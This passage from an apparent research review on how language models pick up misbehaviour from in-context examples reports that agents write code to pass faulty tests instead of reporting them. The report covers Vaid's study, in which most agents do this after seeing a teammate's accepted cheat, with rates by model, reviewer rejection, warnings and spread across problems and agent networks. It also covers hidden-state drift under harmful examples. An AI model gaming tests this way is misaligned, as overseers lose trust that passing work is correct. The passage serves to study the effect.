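Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap for financial advice, 10.9 percentage points. Several other models showed none, so reading harmful text does not generally cause the effect. The effect needed only eight examples. Tests for this kind of misbehavior therefore need to include unrelated questions, and to use shorter prompts as well as very long ones.

### Agents that see a teammate cheat

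AI agents that work in teams see examples that nobody chose as demonstrations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) studied programming agents that could read a record of their teammates' work. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

In the main team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

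| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For GPT-4.1, one cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 62, and two more multiplied them by only about 2.5. The initial rise was much steeper than in the worked case, perhaps because a cheat supplies a working method as well as evidence about what the team permits. Luna's cheating rate was already high without any cheats because the instructions said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

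Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

The habit could carry over to another problem in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rules on the next problem.

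Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Capable models therefore aren't necessarily susceptible to such examples, although Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic.

### Whether the known heads are responsible

None of these studies tests whether the effects depend on FV heads, concept induction heads or symbolic heads. The link is inferred from work on harmless tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy in larger models, so these heads might also pick up unwanted behavior from examples.

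Measurements of hidden states are compatible with this idea. Chen and colleagues tracked the hidden state at the end of one harmful request while increasing the number of harmful examples from one to 16. The state moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. The near-linear addition that Wang and colleagues found in function vectors could produce this drift, but so could many other mechanisms. Chen and colleagues explain the drift as approximately equivalent to fine-tuning and don't trace it to particular heads.

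Vaid trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the probe uses the hidden state as a whole.

The closest evidence about individual heads concerns wrong answers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes earlier work on "false induction heads", which copy untruthful answers from the examples. The models in that work often had the truthful answer in their early layers and switched to the false one in later layers. The 2025 paper studies addition with examples whose answers are all one too high, and finds that previous-token heads also help process false examples. Copying a wrong answer is simpler than deciding whether to refuse.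 Llama 3.1 8B tends to copy an opening word while still refusing, which suggests that different components may control copying and refusal.
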